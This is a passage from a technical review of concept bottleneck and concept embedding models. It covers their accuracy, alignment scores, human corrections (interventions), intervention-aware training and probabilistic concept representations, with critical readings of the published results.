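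A linear predictor can't use this information, because the first product is positive exactly when one concept is true and the other false, which is again XOR. Of the 49 points between the sigmoid model and the CEM, a more flexible label predictor could in principle have recovered about 27, and missing information accounts for the other 22. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) reused the synthetic tasks and attributed the advantage of embeddings on Dot to a lack of information in the concepts, but by this count that explains only part of the advantage.

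CelebA is a cleaner test of missing concepts. A linear layer can recognise any combination of the six labelled attributes by counting how many of them match, so it can separate all 64 combinations, but it doesn't have the other two attributes. The CEM's accuracy of 30.6%, against 25.1% for the sigmoid model, is therefore good evidence that embeddings can supply some of the missing information, although the CEM still misclassified more than two-thirds of the faces. The Boolean model reached 24.2% even with imperfect concept predictions, which suggests that the limit for clean concept values is higher than the 25% that equally common combinations would give.

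The CEM also beat the network without concepts on CelebA, by 3.8 points in the published figures, although the paper's text gives the difference as 5%. The hybrid did almost as well as the CEM, and their confidence intervals overlap. The gain over the network without concepts therefore seems to come from training a wide bottleneck with concept labels, not specifically from having two vectors per concept.

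On CUB, the CEM reached 77.1% accuracy and the sigmoid model 73.0%. The most likely explanation is that the extra information in the embeddings helps make up for errors in the predicted concepts. Missing information and the linear predictor don't explain the difference, because the true concepts identify every species and a linear layer can tell their profiles apart. The size of the gain is uncertain, as the intervals overlap slightly (75.9 to 78.1 for the CEM and 70.4 to 76.3 for the sigmoid model). The CEM outperformed the scalar models in the same experiment, but not the best scalar results on CUB. Koh and colleagues had obtained 77.6% and 80.1% with jointly trained scalar models, using a different image network and training procedure.

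The advantage grew when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained all the models on random subsets of CUB's 112 concepts. Scalar models became less accurate as the subsets shrank, while the accuracy of CEMs and hybrids changed little.

### The concept alignment score

All the models with concept labels predicted the concepts about equally well. But concept accuracy only tests the concept probability, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score to test whether a whole vector represents its concept. The score measures whether examples with similar vectors also have the same concept label. For "has white wings", the calculation has four steps.

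1. Take the mixed vector for "has white wings" from every test photograph.
2. Group the photographs into clusters with similar vectors.
3. Calculate the homogeneity of the clusters, 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C). Here H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept label C, and H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster Π is known.
4. Repeat this with different numbers of clusters, from 2 up to the number of test examples in steps of 50, and average the results.

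The final score is the average over all concepts. As an example of step 3, suppose 100 birds, half of them with white wings, form two clusters of 50. If 45 birds in one cluster and 5 in the other have white wings, knowing a bird's cluster reduces the uncertainty about whether its wings are white from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the homogeneity is 0.53. It would be 1 if the clusters separated the birds perfectly and 0 if each cluster were half white-winged.

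For a scalar model, the researchers clustered the concept's logit. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

| Task | No concepts | Boolean | Sigmoid | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometry | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

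CEMs scored highest on three tasks and within about a point of the best on the other two. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that a CEM's concept representations are at least as interpretable as those of scalar models.

The CUB results make that conclusion hard to accept. The network without concepts scored 82.1, slightly more than either scalar model, even though it was never trained on concept labels and shows users no concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because some concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. Because CUB's cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, clusters that each contain a single species would get a perfect score for every concept. A CEM's high score may therefore partly reflect how well its vectors identify species.

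The scale is also misleading, because the average includes clusterings with almost as many clusters as examples. A cluster with only one example is perfectly homogeneous, whatever the vectors contain. For a concept present in half of the examples, random clusters of equal size would score about 49 out of 100, and they would score higher for rare concepts. The concept-free network's 57.3 on Dot is therefore not far above what meaningless vectors would score.

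The comparison with hybrids also has a problem, because a hybrid has no separate vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead clustered on the concept's own unit together with all the unnamed units. On CUB, that is 1,681 numbers, only one of which belongs to the concept. They call hybrid representations the least faithful, and hybrids did score far below the other concept models on Trigonometry and Dot. But even with this clustering, hybrids scored higher than both scalar models on CUB and CelebA.

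The score also doesn't penalize unrelated information, as long as the clusters still match the concept. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) similarly criticizes existing measures of concept quality for either leaving out the human observer or failing to account for leakage. A later measure, the niche impurity score from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), tests for shared information more directly, by checking how well a concept can be predicted from representations that are supposed to be unrelated to it.

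Plots of individual embeddings support the view that they contain both kinds of information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues projected the vectors for "has white wings" onto two dimensions and found two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for the rest. These contained smaller clusters, and the nearest neighbours of a bird's vector tended to be birds of the same species, so the vectors also contained a good deal of information about species.

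### Does lost information explain the accuracy gaps?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used information-plane analysis to look for a general explanation of the scalar models' low accuracy. This method tracks the mutual information I(X; Ĉ) between the input X and the bottleneck's values Ĉ during training, along with the mutual information I(Ĉ; Y) between those values and the task label Y. The researchers expected that training on both the concepts and the task would make scalar bottlenecks discard information about the input, while wide bottlenecks would keep it.

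As expected, the plotted estimate of I(X; Ĉ) rose throughout training for CEMs and hybrids, while the scalar models tended to lose information about the input. But the network without concepts also tended to lose input information, and it was among the most accurate models on all three synthetic tasks, so this loss is not enough to make a model fail. It can't be the main problem on XOR, where the label requires only two yes/no values.

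The measurements may also be unreliable. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviewed this kind of analysis and pointed out that I(X; Ĉ) is infinite for a network with continuous inputs, no randomness and common activation functions, including the leaky ReLU that CEMs use. To get finite values, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random noise to the bottleneck, with a variance equal to one hundredth of the bottleneck's width. Geiger showed that such estimates mainly reflect geometry, increasing as the network places examples farther apart relative to the noise. The rising curve for CEMs may therefore mean only that their vectors spread out during training. The sigmoid model's values have much less room to spread because they must stay between 0 and 1.

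Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and accuracy on new data more convincing than the evidence for it. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite values by studying layers that output only zeros and ones. They trained 375 networks and often saw compression late in training, but more compressed representations did not consistently go with better accuracy. The limits worked out above for each task explain the scalar models' results more reliably than the information plane does.

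### Correct and deliberately wrong interventions

To test interventions, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts. They published the results as intervention curves, without a table of values.

On both photograph datasets, CEMs became clearly more accurate with more corrections. On CelebA, hybrids started with high accuracy but barely improved, and after several corrections even the scalar models overtook them. Koh and colleagues had predicted this weakness for models with a side channel.

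CEMs gained much less from corrections when they trained without RandInt, which randomly corrects concepts during training. With RandInt, they outperformed the scalar models on CelebA when a person corrected a large share of the concepts. In the main comparison, only the CEMs trained with RandInt, but hybrids that also trained with it still did far worse than CEMs after corrections.

People make mistakes when they correct concepts, so the researchers also ran the experiment with deliberately wrong values. A few wrong values did little harm to CEMs' accuracy, but it fell as the number grew. The Boolean and sigmoid models lost accuracy faster, and the hybrids hardly changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "wrong" embedding still contains useful information about the task, since the CEM computes it from the same photograph.

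A model that gives the right label after a wrong correction must be basing part of its answer on something other than the concept's value. Hybrids were the most robust to wrong values because they made so little use of the concepts. Robustness to wrong values is therefore an advantage only in a model that also responds well to correct ones, as CEMs did. The test also used random wrong values, whereas a person is more likely to confuse similar attributes, such as red and rufous.

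Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state in their abstract that interventions improve the accuracy of CEMs more than that of standard concept bottleneck models. An experiment in their appendix, which compared CEMs with sigmoid models trained jointly, sequentially and independently, shows that this depends on the dataset. On CUB, the joint and independent models tended to respond better than CEMs to correct interventions, but their accuracy dropped quickly when the interventions were wrong. On CelebA, correct interventions improved the sequential and independent models only mildly, and CEMs outperformed them by a large margin.

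The result reverses because CUB's concepts are complete, meaning that they determine the label, while CelebA's are not. Once a person has corrected every concept on CUB, an independently trained label predictor receives exactly the values it trained on, which are enough to identify the species. The remaining variation in a CEM's vectors doesn't help in that case, although it is useful on CelebA.

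These results favour an independently trained scalar bottleneck when the concept set is complete and the people correcting the concepts are reliable. The case for CEMs is strongest when concepts are missing or corrections may be wrong.

### CEMs and hybrids on 28 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared CEMs and hybrids trained on only 28 randomly chosen CUB concepts. The hybrids reached 77.2% task accuracy and the CEMs 76.8%, so attaching the extra capacity to named concepts did not improve accuracy here.

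The CEM's lead of more than six points over the hybrid on the full CUB dataset may be due more to unstable training than to a lasting difference between the two designs. With all 112 concepts, the hybrids reached only 70.7% accuracy, 6.5 points less than with a quarter of the concepts. The confidence interval for the 70.7% figure runs from 64.3 to 77.7, so some of the five runs probably went badly. The CEMs lost only 0.3 points when the researchers removed three-quarters of the concepts.

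The researchers then tested what else the two bottlenecks contained. For each of the 84 concepts left out of training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the bottleneck's values. The probes were right 94.3% of the time on CEMs and 91.8% on hybrids, so the CEM probes made almost a third fewer errors (5.7% versus 8.2%). Always answering "absent" would be right at least about 75% of the time, because a bird can have at most one attribute from each of CUB's 28 groups.

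Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as evidence that CEM bottlenecks are considerably more interpretable. It is more direct evidence that the bottlenecks are richer, since unlabelled concepts are easier to extract from them. A user sees only the probabilities of the 28 named concepts, and would need labels for the other 84 to build probes for them.

### A test by another group, on aircraft engines

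Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the same types of model on simulated sensor data from aircraft engines, predicting how many flight cycles an engine had left before failure. As far as they knew, concept bottleneck models had not been used before to predict a number instead of a class. Each of the four yes/no concepts stated whether one part of the engine had degraded: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine or the low-pressure turbine. These concepts are incomplete because a yes/no value can't express how far the damage has progressed.

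In the first of two experiments, each engine had a single faulty component. The second experiment included engines with faults in both turbines, and used only the two turbine concepts. The table gives the root mean square error in flight cycles. The second ordinary network also predicted the faults, but as a separate output that didn't affect its estimate of the remaining life.

| Model | Single faults | Single faults, after interventions | Single and combined faults |
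|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.79 | – | 6.41 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts faults | 6.27 | – | 6.23 |
| Boolean | 12.50 | 13.59 | 11.20 |
| Sigmoid | 8.08 | 10.87 | 8.13 |
| Hybrid | 6.65 | 6.39 | 6.46 |
| CEM | 6.15 | 5.96 | 6.37 |

The results confirm that CEMs can match ordinary networks when the concept set is incomplete, while scalar models do much worse. They don't show a clear advantage over hybrids. In the first experiment, the CEM had a lower error than the hybrid on 9 of the 16 test engines. Their average errors differed by half a cycle, far less than either model's error varied between engines.

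Forest and colleagues based their interventions on how engines are maintained. When a concept probability rises above 0.5, an expert inspects the component. If it has degraded, the expert sets the concept to 1 for that flight and all later ones, because the component can't recover on its own. This procedure only confirms faults that the model has already detected, so it is a weaker test than correcting concepts at random. The interventions reduced the CEM's error by 3% and the hybrid's by 4%, but made both scalar models worse. In the 2022 experiments on photographs, by contrast, corrections had little effect on hybrids.

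The alignment score was again high for a model that doesn't predict through concepts. In the experiment with combined faults, the ordinary network that also predicted faults scored 83.9 and the CEM scored 82.8.

Forest and colleagues also trained the models with the fan as the only labelled concept. The clearest results came from an engine with a healthy fan and a failing turbine. The sigmoid model's probability that the fan had degraded rose steadily from 0 to about 0.5 as the engine wore out, because the model was using this value to track the remaining life. The CEM's fan probability correctly stayed low, and its predictions were still accurate. Forest and colleagues describe this as accuracy without leakage, but they also found that the CEM stored the remaining life in the fan's inactive embedding, so the vector for a healthy fan contained information about the failing turbine.

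## Training the model to use corrections: intervention-aware models (2023)

RandInt makes CEMs respond better to corrections by setting random concepts to their true values during training. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues pointed out two faults in this method. First, RandInt penalises a wrong label prediction equally however many concepts it has corrected, so training doesn't push the model to do better when it gets more help. Second, it corrects every concept with the same probability, whereas a person with limited time would start with the most useful ones. Their successor to the CEM is the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), which penalises errors more heavily if they remain after many corrections and adds a small network that learns which concept to correct next.

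Which concepts to correct had been an open question since 2020, when Koh and colleagues asked whether corrections would be more effective if that choice depended on the image. Corrections can also increase a model's error. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that this happened on SkinCon, a set of skin images, with jointly and sequentially trained scalar bottlenecks, regardless of how the concepts were chosen. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame such failures on the training loss, which normally doesn't reward a model for responding well to corrections.

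### One training step

An IntCEM has the same encoder and label predictor as a CEM, plus a network, ψ, that serves as its intervention policy, the rule for choosing which concept to correct next. The network takes the mixed concept vectors and a mask that marks which concepts already have their true values, and outputs each concept's probability of being chosen next. On CUB, it chooses among the 28 groups of attributes instead of the 112 separate concepts, because a person corrects whole groups.

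For a bird photograph, a training step has five stages.

1. The encoder computes the embeddings and the concept probabilities, as in a CEM.
2. The model sets each group to its true values with probability 0.25. This initial mask corrects seven of the 28 groups on average. The model then predicts the species.
3. It draws the number of further corrections, T, at random from the whole numbers between 1 and a maximum.
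4. The policy picks a group, and the model sets it to its true values and updates the vectors. This happens T times.
5. The model predicts the species again.

The maximum for T starts at 2 and grows by 0.5% per training step until it reaches 6. On CUB this takes about 220 steps, or 12 passes through the training photographs, which gives the model time to learn reasonable concept vectors before the sequences get long.

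The random choice in stage 4 would normally stop the gradient, because it jumps from one group to another instead of changing smoothly. IntCEM avoids this with Gumbel-Softmax sampling. Suppose the policy gives three groups probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented numbers), whose natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The sampler adds random noise to each, say 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5, which gives −0.41, 0.40 and −1.80. The softmax function raises e to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives 0.29, 0.64 and 0.07. The model corrects the second group, which has the highest value. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution because this makes each group's chance of having the highest value equal to the probability the policy gave it.

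To predict the species, the model uses the hard choice, (0, 1, 0). To calculate gradients, it treats the choice as if it were the smooth one, (0.29, 0.64, 0.07). The gradient can then pass through the correction itself, because IntCEM writes a concept's mixing proportion as

μt + (1 − μ)p,

where p is the concept probability, t is the true value, and μ is 1 for a corrected concept and 0 otherwise. The error in the second species prediction can therefore train the policy as well as the embeddings.

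### Three losses and an oracle

The policy also learns by imitating Skyline, an oracle that always picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct species a probability of 0.3. If correcting the size would raise this to 0.7 and correcting the wing colour would raise it to 0.35, Skyline picks the size. Skyline can be used in training because the training data contain the true label and all the true concepts, but it can't be used for real predictions, where the true label is unknown.

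The rollout loss is −ln of the probability the policy gives Skyline's choice, averaged over the T corrections. If Skyline chooses the size group and the policy gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss for that correction is 1.20; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The model carries out the policy's choices, not Skyline's, so the policy learns what Skyline would do in the situations its own choices lead to.

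The prediction loss combines the two species predictions. If L₀ is the cross-entropy of the prediction in stage 2 and L_T that of the prediction in stage 5, it is

(L₀ + γᵀ L_T) / (1 + γᵀ).

The main experiments use γ = 1.1. With six further corrections, γᵀ = 1.77, so the prediction after the corrections gets 1.77 / 2.77, or about 64%, of the weight, compared with 52% after a single further correction. The extra penalty is therefore mild.

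The third part is the same concept loss as in a CEM. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ_roll × rollout loss + α × concept loss.

A large λ_roll favours big gains from a few corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1 and 5 on each task and kept the one with the best intervention curve on validation data.

### Accuracy before any corrections

The researchers used five tasks, two of which are arithmetic with handwritten digits. In the first, the model is given 12 digits and has to predict whether their sum is at least 30, half of the largest possible total. The first four digits go up to 2, the next four up to 4 and the last four up to 9, so some digits are harder to recognise than others. The concepts are the values of the digits. The second task is an incomplete version of the first, in which only eight of the 12 digits have concept labels.

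The other tasks are CUB with all its concepts, CUB with a quarter of its concept groups (seven groups, containing 22 concepts), and the CelebA face task with six of its eight attributes. All the models for a task had similar architectures, and each figure is an average over five runs. The table gives percentage accuracy for the photographs and AUC multiplied by 100 for the digits, so an AUC figure of 50 is chance.

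| Task | IntCEM | CEM | Joint, sigmoid | Joint, logit | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all labelled | 92.1 | 90.1 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Digits, 8 of 12 labelled | 89.4 | 86.6 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| CUB, all groups | 78.0 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 60.3 | 53.4 |
| CUB, a quarter of the groups | 74.7 | 75.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| CelebA | 38.1 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.5 |

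Missing concepts reduced the scalar models' accuracy far more than the CEM's. When the researchers removed three-quarters of CUB's concept groups, the CEM lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the joint sigmoid and independent models each lost about 15. The joint logit model lost almost 10, but its accuracy on the reduced set varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

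However, the separately trained scalar models look unusually weak on the full CUB. Koh and colleagues reported 76.0% accuracy for independent training in 2020, compared with 60.3% here, although they used a different image network. In the 2023 experiments, the independent model's concept predictions were also less accurate than those of the joint models. When the concepts are complete, the gap between a CEM and a well-tuned independent model is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

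Without any corrections, the IntCEM was seven points ahead of the CEM on CelebA, its largest gain. It was slightly ahead on the digits and slightly behind on both bird tasks, by 1.0 and 0.8 points.

The CelebA gain depends heavily on the rollout loss. With λ_roll at 0.1, the IntCEM reached 30.7%, no better than a CEM, and with λ_roll at 5 it reached 38.1%. Imitating Skyline seems to change the embeddings and not only the policy. But on the reduced CUB, the same increase in λ_roll lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 70.4%, and on the full CUB it lowered the average AUC of the concept predictions from 93.4 to 89.6. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a strong incentive to rely on corrections can lead a model to make more mistakes without them.

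### Accuracy after random corrections

The next table shows what happened on the photographs when the researchers corrected randomly chosen groups.

| Task | Share of groups corrected | IntCEM | CEM | Joint, sigmoid | Joint, logit | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all groups | 25% | 88.5 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| CUB, all groups | 100% | 99.9 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
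| CUB, a quarter of the groups | 25% | 78.3 | 77.8 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 48.2 |
| CUB, a quarter of the groups | 100% | 96.5 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| CelebA | 25% | 42.3 | 33.3 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| CelebA | 100% | 70.0 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 29.4 |

On the full CUB, as in the 2022 experiments, the independent scalar model overtook the CEM once every concept had its true value. It did not overtake the IntCEM, so intervention-aware training removes the CEM's main disadvantage on complete concept sets. On the reduced CUB, the IntCEM started 0.8 points behind the CEM, was 0.5 points ahead after a quarter of the corrections, and finished 5.0 points ahead.

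On CelebA, six corrections raised the IntCEM's accuracy from 38.1% to 70.0%. The independent model, which has only the six true values at that point, reached 29.4%. Most of the IntCEM's accuracy must therefore come from information in its embeddings beyond the labels. Consistent with this, the researchers measured more leakage in IntCEMs than in CEMs on four of the five tasks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* suggests that training with corrections may increase leakage by putting more information about the task into the vectors that match the true concept values.

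Corrections sometimes hurt the scalar models. On the reduced CUB, the joint logit model fell from 68.4% without corrections to 56.3% with half the groups corrected, and recovered only to 65.3% with all of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried adding the prediction and rollout losses to joint scalar models on the reduced CUB. The sigmoid version did not improve. The logit version improved only after many corrections, and its results varied widely between runs. They believe this is partly because a corrected scalar blocks the gradient to the encoder, which also made RandInt unsuitable for some scalar models.

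### Choosing which concept to correct

At test time a person can follow any policy, including one that wasn't used in training. The uncertainty policy selects the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. This takes little compute, but it selects confident mistakes late. If a model gives "has white wings" a probability of 0.1 for a white-winged bird, the policy first selects every concept with a probability closer to 0.5. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still uses this policy, alongside random selection, to compare newer models.

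Cooperative Prediction, or CooP, combines a concept's uncertainty with how much its correction is likely to change the prediction. Suppose the currently predicted species has a probability of 0.6, and a concept has a probability of 0.3. If the concept turned out to be present, the species' probability would fall to 0.2, and if absent, it would rise to 0.65. The expected size of the change is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155.

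CooP prefers concepts with a high value, but a large change need not be a change towards the right answer.

The table gives accuracy after half of the concept groups had been corrected, under five policies.

| Policy | CUB, IntCEM | CUB, CEM | CelebA, IntCEM | CelebA, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.1 | 89.7 | 52.0 | 38.8 |
| Uncertainty | 98.5 | 93.7 | 65.5 | 46.3 |
| CooP | 99.3 | 93.6 | 65.5 | 46.5 |
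| Learned policy, ψ | 99.2 | – | 62.0 | – |
| Skyline | 99.9 | 96.9 | 70.8 | 48.6 |

The IntCEM was more accurate than the CEM under every policy. The choice of policy matters most with few corrections. With a quarter of CUB's groups corrected, an IntCEM reached 88.5% with random choices and 94.7% with CooP. A fixed order that starts with the concepts the model most often gets wrong did no better than random, at 86.9%.

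After many corrections, IntCEMs with random choices overtook CEMs with Skyline's choices. With three-quarters of the groups corrected, IntCEMs reached 99.0% on CUB and 57.0% on CelebA, compared with 97.0% and 48.6% for CEMs. Skyline only picks the best single concept at each step, so some other combination of concepts could do better. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as beating the best performance that a CEM can theoretically achieve.

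The result also doesn't extend to the digit tasks, where the CEM with Skyline stayed ahead of the IntCEM with random choices until the last corrections. With all the digits labelled and three-quarters of them corrected, the CEM scored 99.5 and the IntCEM 97.5. Skyline has an unfair advantage here because it has access to the answer and can reveal the digits that support that answer first. The CEM's score fell to 96.7 once all 12 digits had been corrected to their true values.

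### What the learned policy contributes

To find out whether the policy improves training, the researchers trained IntCEMs using random corrections instead. They also tested these models with random corrections, so the fair comparison is with ordinary IntCEMs tested the same way, here with half of the groups corrected.

| Task | IntCEM | IntCEM trained without ψ | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all labelled | 95.7 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
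| Digits, 8 of 12 labelled | 92.1 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| CUB, all groups | 96.1 | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| CUB, a quarter of the groups | 85.9 | 85.3 | 82.3 |
| CelebA | 52.0 | 40.7 | 38.8 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that using a learned policy during training gives a significant boost, but the boost is clear only on CelebA. On the other four tasks, random corrections during training gave nearly all of the improvement over a CEM.

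The heavier penalty doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. On CUB, IntCEMs responded to corrections about equally well for all values of γ between 0.5 and 2. After six further corrections, the final prediction gets 1.5% of the weight in the prediction loss when γ is 0.5 and 98% when γ is 2. Even when γ is 0.5, the model still trains with the corrections in the initial mask, which may be enough.

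The remaining difference is in the training corrections. An IntCEM makes more of them than RandInt does, and on CUB it makes them in whole groups. On the face task, it can make up to six further corrections in one training step, enough to cover all six concepts, which RandInt very rarely does. The length of the correction sequences seems to matter, since on CUB, IntCEMs improved more slowly with corrections when training allowed only one further correction.

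When used to choose which concepts users should correct, the learned policy performed much like the simpler ones. It was slightly better than CooP on the digits, slightly worse on both bird tasks and clearly worse on CelebA. Learning the policy together with the rest of the model helped on CUB, where a policy trained afterwards on 5,000 of Skyline's choices was no better than random once a quarter of the groups had been corrected. IntCEMs from different runs selected different concepts, though size and the colour of the bird's upper parts were common early choices. This may be because several concepts are about equally useful at the start.

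### Costs and wrong corrections

Training an IntCEM on CUB took 64.9 seconds per epoch and an average of 224 epochs, compared with 40.8 seconds and 174 epochs for a CEM. That works out to about four hours instead of two, although the number of epochs varied widely between runs. Users have to tune λ_roll in addition to the concept-loss weight, and the researchers trained three models per task to choose λ_roll.

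Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the learned policy can make up for the extra training time because it is faster than CooP. On CUB, it took 2.9 milliseconds to choose a concept, while CooP took 4.8. At that rate, it would take about four million choices to make up for the two extra hours of training. CooP also needs tuning, which took up to 45 minutes, but the uncertainty policy needs none and was as fast as the learned policy.

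IntCEMs also respond strongly to wrong corrections, which is a more serious drawback. In tests on CUB and CelebA, a handful of deliberately wrong values drastically reduced an IntCEM's accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the learned policy chose the concepts, because it picks those with the most influence on the label. CEMs had tolerated a few wrong values in the 2022 tests. IntCEM training removes much of that tolerance because it uses only true corrections, so the model learns to rely on them.

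Real corrections are often imperfect. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with those of an expert and of a language model on a synthetic task about robots. In one setting, a scalar bottleneck was 84.5% accurate without corrections. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised accuracy to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with the expert's, but lowered it to 83.9% with the language model's. With up to three corrections, accuracy with the expert's fell to 86.6%. The comparison did not include IntCEMs, whose sensitivity to wrong values could make such losses larger.

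### Tests by other groups

Even with IntCEM training, correcting one concept doesn't change the predicted probabilities of the others. A bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly, but the model doesn't use this. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. With it, IntCEMs needed 11 corrections instead of 20 to reduce the concept loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The gain in task accuracy was smaller.

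Singhi and colleagues also found that this network worked best when it was trained with the policy used at test time. When concepts were corrected at random, a version trained with the uncertainty policy did worse than one trained with random choices. This supports the second complaint about RandInt, that training should reflect how people will choose concepts.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a different approach and penalises excess information in the concept representations during training. It reports that IntCEM was among the models that benefited most.

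The most direct test raises doubts about where IntCEM's advantage comes from. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the official IntCEM and a matching CEM to tell benign from malignant tumours in breast ultrasound images, using six kinds of concept such as the tumour's shape and margin. They scaled each model's response to corrections so that harmful changes were equally large on separate data, then measured cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy. After corrections, the IntCEM's loss was 0.31 lower than the CEM's, but 0.30 of that difference existed before any corrections.

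Both models' initial predictions were poor. The CEM's loss was 0.98 and the IntCEM's was 0.68, while always giving each diagnosis a probability of one half would produce a loss of 0.69. To separate the effect of the corrections from this difference in initial loss, Lai and colleagues took each model's responses to corrections and applied them to the same initial predictions. Each model's responses were more useful when they started from that model's own predictions.

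On CUB, with 50 concepts at a time and an image network that stayed fixed during training, the IntCEM had a slightly higher loss than the CEM, again because of its initial predictions. From a shared start, their losses differed by less than 0.0005. The share of correction sequences that raised the average loss at some point was 12.6 percentage points lower for the IntCEM. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, found that even training on the full-intervention loss does not reliably prevent such sequences.

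These results don't contradict the accuracy gains of 2023. On the full CUB, the IntCEM started a point behind the CEM and finished three points ahead, so its initial predictions can't explain that gain. Scaling the responses also removes differences in how strongly the models respond to corrections, and IntCEM training is partly meant to strengthen that response. The matched comparison on CUB used only single-concept corrections, whereas the IntCEM's lead in 2023 was largest after many groups had been corrected. But the ultrasound results show that a lower loss after corrections can come almost entirely from a lower loss before them, so a fair comparison has to report both.

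## Representing uncertainty about concepts: probabilistic and energy-based models (2023–2026)

The uncertainty policy picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, but a probability near 0.5 can have two different causes. Suppose a model gives "has a white belly" a probability of 0.5. The photograph may show the bird from behind, so that nobody could tell the colour of its belly. Or the belly may be visible, but the model trained on too few similar birds to recognise it. The first case is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, and the second is model (epistemic) uncertainty. A person looking at the same photograph can correct the model only in the second case.

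A probability can also hide the ambiguity altogether. In the bird dataset CUB, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so "white belly" can be labelled "present" even when the belly is out of the frame. A model that recognises the species from the bird's back may then give the concept a probability of 0.95, which predicts the label well but doesn't show the user that the belly is out of view. Training often makes this mismatch between image and label worse, because random cropping and recolouring can remove or change the feature that a label describes.

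In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to address this ambiguity in concept predictions. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept with a probability distribution over vectors, and a wider distribution indicates a more ambiguous image.

### A cloud of vectors for each concept

A ProbCBM starts with an image network that all the concepts share. A small module for each concept then outputs two lists of 16 numbers, the mean μ of the concept's embedding and the variance of each entry. Together they define a Gaussian distribution over possible embeddings, centred on μ. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so the entries vary independently.

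Each concept also has two anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". The model learns the anchors during training, and they are the same for every image. To predict a concept, it draws 50 vectors z from the cloud and averages the value of

σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where ‖z − z⁺‖ is the distance from z to the positive anchor, a is a learned positive number and σ is the sigmoid function. A vector closer to the positive anchor gives a probability above 0.5. For example, if a is 5 and a vector lies 1.0 from the positive anchor and 1.4 from the negative one, the result is σ(2) = 0.88. A second vector at distances of 1.3 and 1.1 gives σ(−1) = 0.27. With only these two draws, the concept probability would be 0.57.

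To predict the class, the model joins the sampled vectors of all the concepts and applies a linear layer, which produces a 128-entry class embedding. Each class has its own anchor, and the closer the embedding is to a class's anchor, the more probable that class is. The model again averages over the 50 draws.

Kim and colleagues compute a concept's uncertainty directly from its covariance, without sampling. They use the geometric mean of the variances, which reflects the volume of the embedding's distribution. For an embedding with two entries and variances of 0.04 and 0.25, this is √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.1. For class uncertainty, they use the determinant of the class embedding's covariance matrix, which they calculate from the concept covariances and the weights of the linear layer.

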